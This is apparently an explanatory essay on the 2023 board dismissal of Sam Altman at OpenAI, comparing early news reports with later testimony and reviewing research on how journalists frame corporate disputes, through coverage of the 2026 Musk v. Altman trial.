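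Sutskever's change of side weakened the legitimacy of the dismissal. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and the last co-founder on the board, and without him only three outsiders supported the decision. Those three were still a majority of the board, which had four members after Altman and Brockman left, and under the bylaws they could even have removed him.

On the Monday he apologised publicly, writing that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI". According to Fortune (2026), he testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. At the trial he called this "a Hail Mary". The Financial Times reports that staff had also pressed him all weekend to change sides. Fear for the company and pressure from colleagues could easily both have influenced him.

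The directors still had leverage because only they could lawfully reappoint Altman or choose their own successors, and a lawsuit would have taken time. This probably explains why the settlement gave Altman less than he and the staff had asked for. He had wanted everyone who voted for his dismissal to leave the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at that point. Altman also had to accept an investigation instead of being cleared in advance.

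Microsoft did not get everything it wanted either. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella wanted OpenAI's governance to change because "surprises are bad", but the interim board had no Microsoft director. Toner and McCauley, the two independent directors who had pressed hardest for oversight, had left the board. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, testified that she worried about their replacements' lack of similar safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

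### One employee's choice

Suppose an employee owns 0.01 per cent of OpenAI. At the planned valuation of $86 billion, her holding is worth $8.6 million. Share sales often let employees sell only part of what they own, but assume that she can sell her whole holding, and that it is worth nothing if the sale collapses.

Suppose she thinks the sale has a 90 per cent chance of going ahead if Altman returns, and a 20 per cent chance if he does not. Her holding is worth about $7.7 million on average in the first case and $1.7 million in the second. His return is therefore worth roughly $6 million to her, even if she believes everything the directors have said about him.

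That explains what she would want, but not why she would sign. One more name on a list of hundreds changes very little. Without another job to go to, she might prefer to let her colleagues make the threat, in case the board refused their demands.

Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of signing the letter. If the board refused its demands, an employee who had signed could move with her colleagues to a large company with plenty of computing power. She might still lose her OpenAI shares, since the letter mentioned jobs at Microsoft but no compensation for lost equity. But staying would not save the shares if everyone else left, and staying behind looked worse as more people signed.

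This also made the threat easier for the directors to believe. They never tested it, so nobody knows how many of the 745 or so would have left.

### Why people signed

Some employees were loyal to Altman and Brockman. Three researchers resigned on the Friday, before there was a letter to sign or a public offer from Microsoft. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote that without the two men "there will be no OpenAI left to govern", and that the staff were united.

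Other employees were afraid of losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of equity, according to a 2025 account quoted by Slashdot. The account also mentions the fear that OpenAI would never realise its potential, though the two fears are hard to separate for someone with shares.

Employees also faced pressure to conform. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had reason to discount the employees' letter, since she lost her board seat because of it. Still, only about 25 people had not signed by the end, few enough for colleagues to notice who they were.

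The letter's signatories complained most about how the board had behaved. They accused the directors of never providing "any written evidence" despite many requests, as quoted in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a copy of a Wired report. An employee could resent this without having any opinion on whether Altman was honest.

The signatures are poor evidence that 97 per cent of the staff trusted Altman. Sutskever, who wrote the memo against him, and Murati, who supplied much of it, both signed. Campbell also signed, but testified that she did so only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. All three wanted OpenAI to survive, and by Monday Altman's return looked like the only way to achieve that.

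### Anthropic and the case for letting OpenAI close

The directors briefly considered another way to keep OpenAI going without Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever describes a proposal, made on the Saturday or Sunday, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The discussions ended almost at once.

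Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner disputed this in a public reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, writing that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. Sutskever's testimony is good evidence that the call took place, because he was on it. It is weaker evidence of what his colleagues thought, especially because he could not clearly remember anyone arguing for a merger.

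A merger would have given the board experienced managers who took safety seriously. It would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from leaving, and many of them might have liked working for a rival even less than working for Shear.

Executives said that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would be against its mission. Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The staff quoted her answer in their letter as proof that the board was unfit. Sutskever confirmed the substance of it under oath and thought that she had put it even more bluntly.

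Toner's remark is easy to defend as a principle. If a company starts to work against the purpose its nonprofit directors serve, closing it may be the right decision. Even Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree. Threats that the company would collapse would also have had much less effect on a board willing to accept that outcome.

In November 2023, though, closing OpenAI would probably not have stopped its work, because much of the staff would have moved to Microsoft, where the directors answered to shareholders and no charity had the final say. Sutskever's own answer for that moment was "definitely" no. Microsoft's offer made the case for closure far weaker, because OpenAI's directors could destroy the company without slowing the research or making it safer.

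### Would a fuller explanation have changed the result?

The directors had Sutskever's memo but told the staff almost nothing about its contents. Nadella could not get specifics from them either. He testified that he had wondered about "jealousies", and he called the affair "amateur city". A clear account of the complaints would at least have answered the charge that there was no evidence, and might have made some of the signatories hesitate.

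But Murati and Sutskever signed even though they already knew the evidence. An explanation also would not have rescued the share sale or persuaded Microsoft to let Altman go to a competitor.

The board would also have found it hard to give a full explanation. So much of the memo came from Murati that publishing it would have exposed her while she was running the company. She could have spoken up herself, but Toner testified that Murati was not interested in telling her team about her part in the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The memo also contained unchecked stories, and if anyone named in them had publicly contradicted it, the board could have looked worse than it did by keeping quiet.

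The directors' best chance to resist the reversal was on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. If Murati had publicly confirmed the main complaints then, the staff might have split, and a letter with 400 names would have been much easier to resist than one with 745. That could have given the directors more time and better terms, but it would probably not have kept Altman out for good unless they had also persuaded Nadella not to hire him.

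## What did early news reports of the dismissal get right and wrong?

Reporters who covered the dismissal in November and December 2023 were mostly right about events and much less reliable about motives. They correctly described a quarrel over Toner's paper, talks about Altman's return and complaints from his senior managers. But several widely repeated stories gave the impression that the directors had acted to slow OpenAI down, and little of the later evidence supports that.

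The table compares seven claims with what witnesses and documents have since shown. The claims come from The Information (a technology news site), The Verge, The Atlantic, The New York Times, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), The Washington Post, and commentators who blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. "Unsupported" means that people who took part have contradicted the claim, or have explained the dismissal at length without mentioning it.

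| Report (2023) | Kind of source | Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 17 November | Unnamed people; transcript of a staff meeting | Staff had argued about safety, which "could explain" the dismissal | Safety worries were real, but the directors' stated reason is candour | Partly supported |
| The Verge, 18 November | Unnamed people | The board had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman, then hesitated | The talks took place, but failed the next day | Partly supported: talks yes, agreement uncertain |
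| The Atlantic, 19 November | Ten current and former employees; a 2019 email | ChatGPT deepened a split between rival "tribes", which led to the crisis | Good evidence of a split, little that it caused the dismissal | Partly supported |
| The New York Times, 21 November | An email from Altman; unnamed people | Altman and Toner quarrelled over her paper, and he discussed removing her | Directors confirm the quarrel | Supported |
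| Reuters, 22 November | Two unnamed people | A letter about a dangerous discovery contributed to the dismissal | Absent from the directors' reported reasons | Letter still unknown; influence unsupported |
| Commentators, November | Directors' known associations | Effective altruists staged a coup to slow AI | Two directors had ties to the movement, but the directors deny the motive | Unsupported |
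| The Washington Post, December | Unnamed people | Senior staff's complaints about abusive conduct were a major factor | Toner and Murati describe such complaints | Supported |

### The story that the board wanted to slow down

At 7:13 p.m. in California on the day of the dismissal, The Information published a short briefing about a split over safety. The full article was careful about cause, saying that the dismissal "followed" arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The reporters had a transcript of a staff meeting where at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". The suggested motive, that Sutskever might have thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly, was something some employees inferred from that question.

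Other outlets were less cautious. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that a dispute over safety policy had "triggered" the crisis, citing The Information. The Japan Times (2023) cited one unnamed person who listed disagreements over safety, the speed of development and commercialisation. An article in Deccan Herald had better sourcing. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he worried that Altman was paying too little attention to the technology's dangers, and two of them added that Sutskever resented his own reduced role.

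Sutskever's later testimony confirms that he worried about safety, but his memo to the directors accused Altman of lying and undermining his executives. The reporters were right about one director's general outlook, but readers could easily mistake it for the whole board's reason for dismissing Altman.

The Atlantic's article, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, had the best evidence of a wider split. Hao and Warzel spoke to ten current and former employees, and Altman had written about "tribes" at OpenAI in a 2019 email to staff. In an interview, *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), Hao described one group that was excited about building products and another that had joined because it believed the nonprofit could stop commercialisation if necessary. The second group grew more afraid of what OpenAI was building after ChatGPT's success.

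The split is a poor explanation for the dismissal. Altman's email was four years old by then, and the two groups did not take opposite sides in the crisis, since Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, signed the letter demanding Altman's return. But the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) thought the article "strongly supports the theory" that the whole affair came from disagreements over speed and caution. Hao was less sure. She told Hendrix that the leadership had clashed and the board had acted on it, but when he asked whether anyone knew exactly why Altman was fired, she answered, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea."

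Commentators who blamed effective altruism were right that some directors had ties to the movement. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published on the Monday of the crisis, noted that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the movement, whose donors were early funders of research into long-term risks from AI. D'Angelo had a looser connection, as a director of Asana, a software company co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to effective altruist causes. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) cited unnamed observers who described Toner as wanting to move much more slowly than Altman, and quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI".

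The theory does not easily fit the people who did most to start the process. Sutskever approached Toner, and most of his screenshots came from Murati, who was then running much of OpenAI's product work. Toner's denial that the board wanted to slow OpenAI's work was also public by early December, when Fortune (2023) quoted it. It is reasonable to guess that Toner and McCauley's worries about AI catastrophe may have led them to judge an evasive chief executive more harshly than other directors would, but that is very different from planning a coup to delay a product.

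### Q*

Reuters published its report the day after OpenAI announced Altman's return. Two unnamed people told the agency that several researchers had sent the board a letter about a discovery that the researchers said could threaten humanity. The two people described the letter and the algorithm as key developments before the dismissal. They also said the letter was only one item in a long list of grievances, according to ForkLog's *Media*, a summary of the Reuters story.

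The discovery concerned a project called Q*, pronounced "Q star". Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the system seemed able to do basic mathematics without outside help. Some observers thought this implied that it could reason logically, and saw it as a step towards artificial general intelligence.

The report combined three claims that need to be checked separately. ForkLog reported that OpenAI acknowledged in an internal memo that the project existed. It is still unknown whether the directors received a letter like the one described, or exactly what it contained. The claim that the letter influenced them is unsupported, since neither the board's statements nor the reported testimony of Toner and McCauley includes it among the reasons for the dismissal.

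Witnesses' silence about Q* is weaker evidence than a denial, because they mainly answer what lawyers ask them. But Musk's lawyers were arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and a dangerous discovery that alarmed the board would have helped their case. They would have had strong reason to use any good evidence that Q* led to the dismissal.

Readers could easily miss the qualification about other grievances. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, wrote the next morning that the discovery "may have contributed" to the dismissal, which fairly reflected the Reuters report. But the full headline mentioned a breakthrough that could "threaten humanity" alongside Altman's removal, and many readers would have inferred a connection. By the end of the month, several sources had disputed both the importance of the advance and its role in the dismissal,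 according to Columbia Journalism Review. Hendrix suspected that the speculation helped OpenAI by making its products seem "both powerful and fearsome".

### Toner's paper

New York Times reporters had seen an email in which Altman complained about *Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper Toner had co-written. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises the passages he objected to. *Decoding Intentions* criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have started, and praised Anthropic for initially holding back its own chatbot, Claude.

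Altman thought the timing made this worse, because the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* quotes him as writing that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." The Times also reported that he had raised the possibility of removing Toner and that the directors had been arguing about who should fill empty board seats.

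Later testimony, including Sutskever's, supports the main points of the early reports, but the quarrel over the paper was probably less important than they suggested. In her May 2024 interview, Toner said the press had "way overplayed" the paper, because the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal when the argument took place in late October. Al-Sibai, summarising the Times, had written that this conflict was apparently "the main catalyst" for the dismissal.

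According to Toner, Altman damaged trust by lying to other directors to get her off the board. Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker came close to this account at the time, reporting from a single unnamed source that Altman had set directors against one another to remove her. McCauley's later denial that she had wanted Toner to leave fits his report well.

The Times also reported an earlier attempt to remove Altman. According to Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, three unnamed people told the newspaper that a senior scientist and other researchers had asked the board to push him out before they left to found Anthropic. Sutskever gave a similar account under oath, but said that Dario Amodei had wanted Brockman fired. Amodei may have wanted both men gone, or the newspaper's sources may have misremembered or misunderstood which one he wanted to remove.

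### Altman's return

The Verge reported on Saturday that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and reinstate Altman, but had then "waffled". This report might have looked false once the directors appointed Emmett Shear on Sunday night.

A report of negotiations is accurate if the talks were taking place, on roughly the terms described, when it appeared, even if they later failed. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) lists several signs that they were taking place. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told staff that Saturday night that the company was "optimistic" about Altman's return, and by Sunday Altman was in OpenAI's building. Texts shown at the trial also suggest how uncertain the outcome was. Fortune reports that while Altman was out of the job, he asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is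 very bad."

The Decoder's statement about The Information, by contrast, was wrong when it appeared, because The Information had only suggested a possible cause.

The agreement "in principle" is harder to confirm. Fortune (2023) also reported it, adding that the directors were vetting possible successors but had refused to resign officially. They could have accepted the general idea but rejected every list of new directors, in which case both outlets were right. People pushing for Altman's return may also have described a proposal as an agreement to make his return look inevitable and put more pressure on the board.

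Other stories from that weekend varied in accuracy. Bloomberg reported that a new board would include Bret Taylor and someone from Microsoft. Taylor joined, but Microsoft got only a non-voting observer. The New York Times reported that Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company to investors, which fits Nadella's later testimony that he feared they would start one.

### The complaints about Altman's conduct

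The Washington Post's December report on senior employees' complaints has held up best as an explanation of the dismissal, because Toner and Murati later described much the same behaviour. The employees had also complained that Altman caused delays at the company. Some of his own managers apparently thought he was slowing them down, which makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between a fast chief executive and a cautious board.

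The Post had also linked Altman's earlier departure from Y Combinator to the same kind of behaviour. This claim is less certain because the version in Sutskever's memo was third-hand. If the newspaper's sources had heard it through the same people, the memo does not independently confirm the Post's report.

### Why reporters went wrong

The board accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, and others at OpenAI then offered their own explanations. Sutskever told staff that the dismissal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", which some employees took as a reference to speed. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communication.

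Lightcap's explanation was close to the one OpenAI gave after the WilmerHale review, but it was misleading because some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety reviews and the start-up fund. News outlets quoted him accurately, but anyone relying on his memo would have concluded that safety played no part in the dismissal. Sutskever's remark might have led readers to conclude that the dismissal was entirely about safety.

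The directors did little to correct either impression. Toner declined to comment when Casey Newton, Platformer's editor, emailed her. Newton thought the board had made Altman "the protagonist and hero of this story" by keeping quiet.

Altman's supporters were much more active. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, helped Altman plan his return and sent a journalist negative information about the board. By Sunday, Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were pressing the directors to resign. Any of them might have told reporters the truth, but they also had an interest in how the weekend's events looked. Hao said at the time that there had been many leaks and that it was "really unclear who is driving the narratives".

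Reporters probably misread Murati's position most. She answered one of Altman's public messages that weekend with a blue heart, and news reports placed her firmly on his side. She had also supplied most of the evidence against him, which hardly anyone outside the board's discussions could have guessed.

Reporters were also working very quickly. The Stack, a technology news site, warned readers that the latest announcements might change overnight and called the affair "borderline unreportable". Columbia Journalism Review still made mistakes almost two weeks after the dismissal. It misquoted the board as calling Altman "less than candid" and described the planned sale of employees' shares as an initial public offering.

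### How the accepted account changed

For six months, the public knew more about the board's clumsiness than about its complaints. Fortune (2024) wrote that Altman had seemed to be the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs". That changed on 28 May 2024, when Toner, who had been on the board, finally gave specific examples under her own name in an interview. The interview came when Altman was already facing criticism over agreements that restricted what former employees could say about OpenAI.

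Toner said the directors had not acted sooner because Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" (Fortune, 2024). Her account of the pattern is plausible but hard to test, because she concedes that each episode had a possible innocent explanation. Journalists still had only one side's description of most of the episodes.

Books published in 2025 shifted attention from Toner to Altman's executives. Keach Hagey's account, which The Wall Street Journal excerpted that March, gave Sutskever and Murati central roles and added detail about the missing safety approvals. Hao's *Empire of AI*, published in May, also described their part in the dismissal. The dispute now looked more like one that had started inside Altman's management team than one between outsiders and a founder, as many people had understood it.

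Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* called Hagey's book the most thorough explanation to date. The headline was slightly overstated, since Sutskever had not yet testified and would later correct part of Hagey's account. Newton's opinion of the directors' competence had hardly changed since 2023. In *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?*, asator quotes him as writing that, whatever their reasons, the directors "failed to be good stewards of the institution".

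Some of the later coverage repeated old evidence. Fortune (2025) described a long report on OpenAI's leadership that drew on legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and earlier news stories, and much of its information had already appeared elsewhere. Such a collection is useful, but ten articles based on the same interview count as only one piece of evidence.

The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026, which ran to 16,000 words (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*), added more of the underlying documents, drawing on memos by Sutskever and Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the journalists described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei had left OpenAI by 2021, so his observations from inside the company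 might help to establish a long pattern, but they cannot show what Altman told the board about ChatGPT or GPT-4.

At the trial a month later, witnesses addressed part of this account under oath. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He therefore began well before the argument over Toner's paper and before a November 2023 product launch that had reportedly infuriated him. Those events could not have prompted his effort, though either could have hardened his view. Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had accused Altman of lying to or misleading them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

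### What reporters could have known

No reporter could reasonably have reconstructed the full story that week. Sutskever's memo was secret, and the sworn testimony was years away.

Reporters knew some facts that counted against the theory that the board dismissed Altman for moving too fast. The board had twice cited his lack of candour as its reason, and by Monday Shear had publicly ruled out a specific disagreement about safety as the cause. Nobody had named a product that the directors had tried to stop. The theory of a coup by effective altruists also didn't explain why Sutskever and D'Angelo, whose votes were needed, had supported the dismissal.

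Journalists had good reason to doubt the official statement, because companies often use vague language to hide why someone left, and equally good reason to doubt unnamed people who were trying to reverse the decision. A careful reporter could have written on 20 November that the directors accused Altman of misleading them but refused to say how, and that staff had long disagreed about safety, with no clear sign that this had led to his dismissal. Reporters could also have told readers whether an unnamed source wanted Altman back, often without revealing who the source was.

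## How do journalists frame board disputes, and does the framing matter?

Journalists have often framed OpenAI's disputes as contests between powerful people. Critics say this hides what is at stake for everyone else. They are partly right, although nobody can cover a dispute over a chief executive's honesty without discussing his character. Research on politics suggests that some of this coverage makes audiences more cynical. The evidence that coverage changes a company's decisions is weaker, and it comes from firms very unlike OpenAI.

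### How researchers measure frames

Researchers usually measure frames by asking the same yes-or-no questions about every story in a sample. Semetko and Valkenburg (2000), in *Framing European Politics*, wrote 20 such questions to detect five frames:

- conflict, which stresses disagreement between people, groups or countries
- human interest, which gives an issue a human face or an emotional angle
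- economic consequences, which presents an issue through the money that someone stands to gain or lose
- morality, which puts an issue in the context of religious or moral rules
- responsibility, which credits or blames a government, group or individual for a problem or its solution

For the conflict frame, coders asked whether a story reflected disagreement, whether one side reproached another, and whether the story referred to two or more sides. A story's score is the share of "yes" answers, so two out of three gives 0.67.

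Four coders applied the questions to Dutch newspaper and television news from May and June 1997, when European leaders were meeting in Amsterdam. On a test sample of 100 stories, they agreed at least 92 per cent of the time on every question. Across about 2,600 stories, responsibility had the highest average score (0.50), followed by conflict (0.39), economic consequences (0.18), human interest (0.17) and morality (0.02). Serious outlets used the conflict frame more than sensationalist ones, so a heavy emphasis on conflict is not a sign of tabloid journalism. The sober newspaper NRC Handelsblad averaged 0.49 for conflict, compared with 0.32 for the more popular Telegraaf.

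The responsibility questions would need rewriting for a company. Semetko and Valkenburg gave higher scores to stories that held the government responsible and lower scores to stories that blamed an individual, so an article that only blamed Altman or the directors would get a low score for responsibility.

They also asked whether a story referred to winners and losers. They expected the answers to correlate with those to the other conflict questions, such as whether the story reported a disagreement, but the link was weak, so they dropped the question from the scale.

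Scholars of political journalism separately measure the strategic game frame, which presents a dispute as a contest, with attention to tactics, winners and losers. Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese (2011), in *The framing of politics as strategy and game*, reviewed the research and found that scholars had defined the frame in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. They proposed eight standard indicators. Four detect a "game" frame: opinion polls, election outcomes, winners and losers, and the language of sport and war. The other four detect a "strategy" frame: tactics, motives, personality and style, and the media's own part in events. They also proposed judging whether the contest or the substance dominates the whole story, with extra weight for the headline and opening.

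Some researchers distinguish strategy coverage, which is about politicians' motives and tactics, from game coverage, which is about polls and who is winning, because the two seem to affect audiences differently. In several experiments, people who saw strategy coverage became more cynical. There is less evidence that game coverage does much harm, and it may make people more interested.

Contest stories are also convenient for reporters because they are quick to write and need less research than stories about complicated policy questions. They also let reporters describe tactics without saying who is right. In one Norwegian study in the review, the frame's share of election coverage rose from 57 per cent three weeks before the vote to 72 per cent one week before it. Altman's dismissal brought a new deadline almost every day. Reporters could find out who was in OpenAI's building on the Sunday,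 but not what Altman had told the directors about a safety review.

### One invented story, coded under two frames

Suppose a newspaper publishes this item about a fictional company:

> Calder Labs will release its new model six weeks late after the board sided with its head of safety, Ruth Okafor, against its chief executive, Dan Reeve. The decision is a defeat for Reeve, who wanted to beat a rival to market, two people close to him said. Analysts expect the delay to cost $40 million in sales. In 4 of 50 tests, the model had helped a user break into a simulated company network.

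The table applies Semetko and Valkenburg's questions about economic consequences. It also applies the strategic game indicators that make sense for a company, leaving out those about polls and elections.

| Frame | Does the item mention... | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic consequences | financial losses or gains? | Yes | $40 million in sales |
| Economic consequences | costs or the degree of expense? | No | Nothing on the price of the extra safety work |
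| Economic consequences | the economic results of a course of action? | Yes | The delay reduces sales |
| Strategic game | winners and losers? | Yes | "a defeat for Reeve" |
| Strategic game | the language of sport or war? | Yes | "defeat", "beat a rival" |
| Strategic game | tactics? | Yes | Launching before a rival |
| Strategic game | motives? | Yes | What Reeve wanted |
| Strategic game | personality or style? | No | |
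| Strategic game | the media's own part? | No | |

The item scores 0.67 for economic consequences and has four of the six strategic game indicators. An article written only in the economic frame would report what the delay cost but might not mention that a board had overruled a chief executive. If the article covered only the contest, readers would learn that Reeve lost, but not how much the delay cost.

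Neither set of questions covers the last sentence, the only one that helps a reader judge whether the delay was right. Semetko and Valkenburg designed their 20 questions for politics, and none is directly about whether a story gives evidence of a danger. Anyone coding coverage of AI releases should add a question about what the tests showed.

The order of the sentences matters too. If an editor moved the test result to the top, under the headline "Calder delays model that helped testers break into network", and put Reeve's defeat at the end, every answer in the table would stay the same. But a coder following Aalberg and colleagues, who give more weight to the headline and opening, would probably say that substance dominated the story.

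### What people posted about Altman's dismissal

Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, studied LinkedIn and X posts about Altman's dismissal. Their results show how people in and around the industry discussed the crisis, but provide little evidence of how journalists framed it, because the study did not cover newspapers.

They collected the two sets of posts in different ways. On 14 December 2023 they searched LinkedIn for Altman's name, his name as a hashtag, and posts that tagged him. They ran each search twice, sorting once by relevance and once by date, and gathered 1,900 posts from the previous month.

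X had closed its research access that year, so the researchers worked from a list of accounts. They ran six Google searches, for AI research, AI justice, AI safety, AI ethics, AI risk and AI harms, and listed 101 organisations from the results. They then looked for three people with X accounts at each organisation. In the first week of January 2024, they collected the 1,700 posts those people had made since 16 November. About 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI.

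Stanusch and Rogers then used software to map the posts, linking hashtags that appeared together on LinkedIn and accounts that reposted one another on X. They chose posts from each main cluster to read closely. From LinkedIn they took ten posts per cluster, plus the 50 posts tagging Altman that drew the most engagement. From X they took the four most-liked posts by each cluster's two most prominent accounts.

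Unlike Semetko and Valkenburg, they did not start with a list of frames. They noted keywords and hashtags, worked out which people and issues these stood for, and grouped the results into broader themes. They call the themes "imaginaries", meaning widely shared pictures of what a technology is and where it is going. They name three as dominant:

- Longtermism, in posts about artificial general intelligence, human extinction and whether the Q* project was a step towards either
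- Regulatory ambivalence, in posts that wanted rules for AI but doubted that governments were competent to write them, and often preferred to leave the job to the technology industry
- Techno-hagiography, in posts that praised Altman as a lone genius and returning hero (a hagiography is an admiring life of a saint), including one that compared him to Hercules

Stanusch and Rogers argue that these themes help the industry deal with criticism. In what they call "premediation", talk of a future superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI already causes. In "preclusion", the industry admits that a problem exists but presents itself as the best party to solve it.

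X users also raised themes other than the industry's. Some wanted urgent government regulation and did not trust companies to regulate themselves. Others criticised the dominance of white men in the industry, or what they saw as its bias against Palestinians. Stanusch and Rogers found no comparable discussion of AI's effects on the climate or on workers.

The researchers treat the opposition on X as a sign that the industry does not yet control how people imagine AI's future. But their sampling could explain much of the difference between the platforms. Anyone who wrote about Altman could appear in the LinkedIn sample, while the X sample came from organisations found partly by searching for "AI justice", "AI ethics" and "AI harms", which was bound to turn up critics. The researchers accept that different starting points could have produced different data, and that their sample leans towards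 English speakers, richer countries and people in management.

The study also did not count how many posts expressed each theme, so it shows that the themes were present and prominent but not what share of the discussion they made up. The argument about what the themes do for the industry is an interpretation. Someone who posts about human extinction may simply be worried about it, even if the worry is useful to a company.

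The board said it fired Altman because he had not been candid with his directors, but none of the three themes is about his candor. Users had almost no facts about it, so they argued about things they already cared about. Many LinkedIn users instead used the crisis to advertise courses, companies or their own skills.

### How news coverage of AI grew

Journalists were writing far more about AI by the time of the dismissal than a year earlier. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is a historical record of how the subject became big news. It uses 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, collected from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites and published between the end of May 2022 and the end of May 2023, with ChatGPT's launch in the middle.

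In this study, "frame" means a semantic frame, a term from linguistics for a type of situation with standard roles. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the frame is a warning, the artists are the speakers and the images are the topic. Software labelled the frames in about 49,000 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers compared how often each frame appeared before and after the launch. They also read samples of 200 sentences on AI as a danger and on AI as something like a person.

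One study of news sites found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage focused more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with dangers and risks. Reporters could therefore fit Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 into a familiar story about AI's dangers, but the study doesn't show whether they did, because its data end in May 2023. It also excluded subscription sites, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, which broke some of the main stories about OpenAI's board.

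GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* charts mentions of OpenAI and Altman on American cable channels. The largest burst of mentions that year came when Altman lost his job. Business channels generally mentioned the company more than general news channels did, though Fox Business and CNN were almost level. These counts don't show whether presenters talked about safety, money or the fight for control.

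A single article could do all three. Columbia Journalism Review opened its account by comparing the crisis to an episode of the television satire *Silicon Valley*. It then explained how the cost of computing power had pushed OpenAI towards investors, and how researchers disagree about AI's dangers. It concluded that supporters of faster research "appear to have won the day". A researcher coding this article could record both the contest and the substance, but would find it hard to say which dominated.

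### The 2026 trial as a contest

By the time *Musk v. Altman* reached a jury, both men were famous and many people disliked them. Semafor joked that the jurors were "deciding who's less popular, Elon Musk or Sam Altman" and said the case was really about emotion, despite the lawyers' arguments about nonprofit governance. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, introduced a podcast episode with a list of soap opera ingredients, including backstabbing and secret diary entries, and its further reading included an article about the cushions people sat on in court.

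Roth (2026) made the fullest criticism of this coverage in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, an opinion article for the news site Truthout. Roth argued that stories about races and rivals treat the public as bystanders who can only start using AI or fall behind. Reporters kept writing that the case would shape the future of AI, but Roth said they almost never examined whose future that was or how the technology was shifting power in society. He wanted them to follow the journalism professor Jay Rosen's advice to cover "not the odds, but the stakes".

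Some coverage of the trial did discuss the military use and regulation of AI. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for wanting to restrict the use of its AI in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that rivals had then accepted the terms Anthropic refused. After the verdict, The San Juan Daily Star carried an analysis that quoted a 2015 email, shown at the trial, in which Altman told Musk that they would "aggressively support all regulation". The analysis contrasted this with the industry's later dislike of regulation and with how little resistance AI companies now face from Congress, the courts or investors.

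The Intercept (2026) made a point closer to Roth's, contrasting Musk's courtroom visions of an AI apocalypse with Google's move into classified military work the same week. But The Intercept is hardly part of the establishment press that Roth was criticising, so its article does not count against his criticism the way the Axios article does.

Neither a few good articles nor the example of the cushions can show whether most coverage was good or bad. Settling the argument would require a count of news stories like Semetko and Valkenburg's, with questions about each story's coverage of regulation, jobs, military use and safety tests.

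Some stories also moved from the rivalry to wider problems in the AI industry. The day after the verdict, Axios' *AI+* (2026) called the whole industry the loser, arguing that the trial had confirmed a public fear that money, power and personal feuds drive the people building AI. The University of Sydney's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman* summarises an article by Rob Nicholls, who thought the case had opened Silicon Valley's "normally sealed boardrooms" by revealing diaries, internal messages and personnel memos that reflected badly on OpenAI's governance. Although those documents read like gossip, they were the substance of the case for anyone interested in how boards control executives.

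### When personal detail belongs in the story

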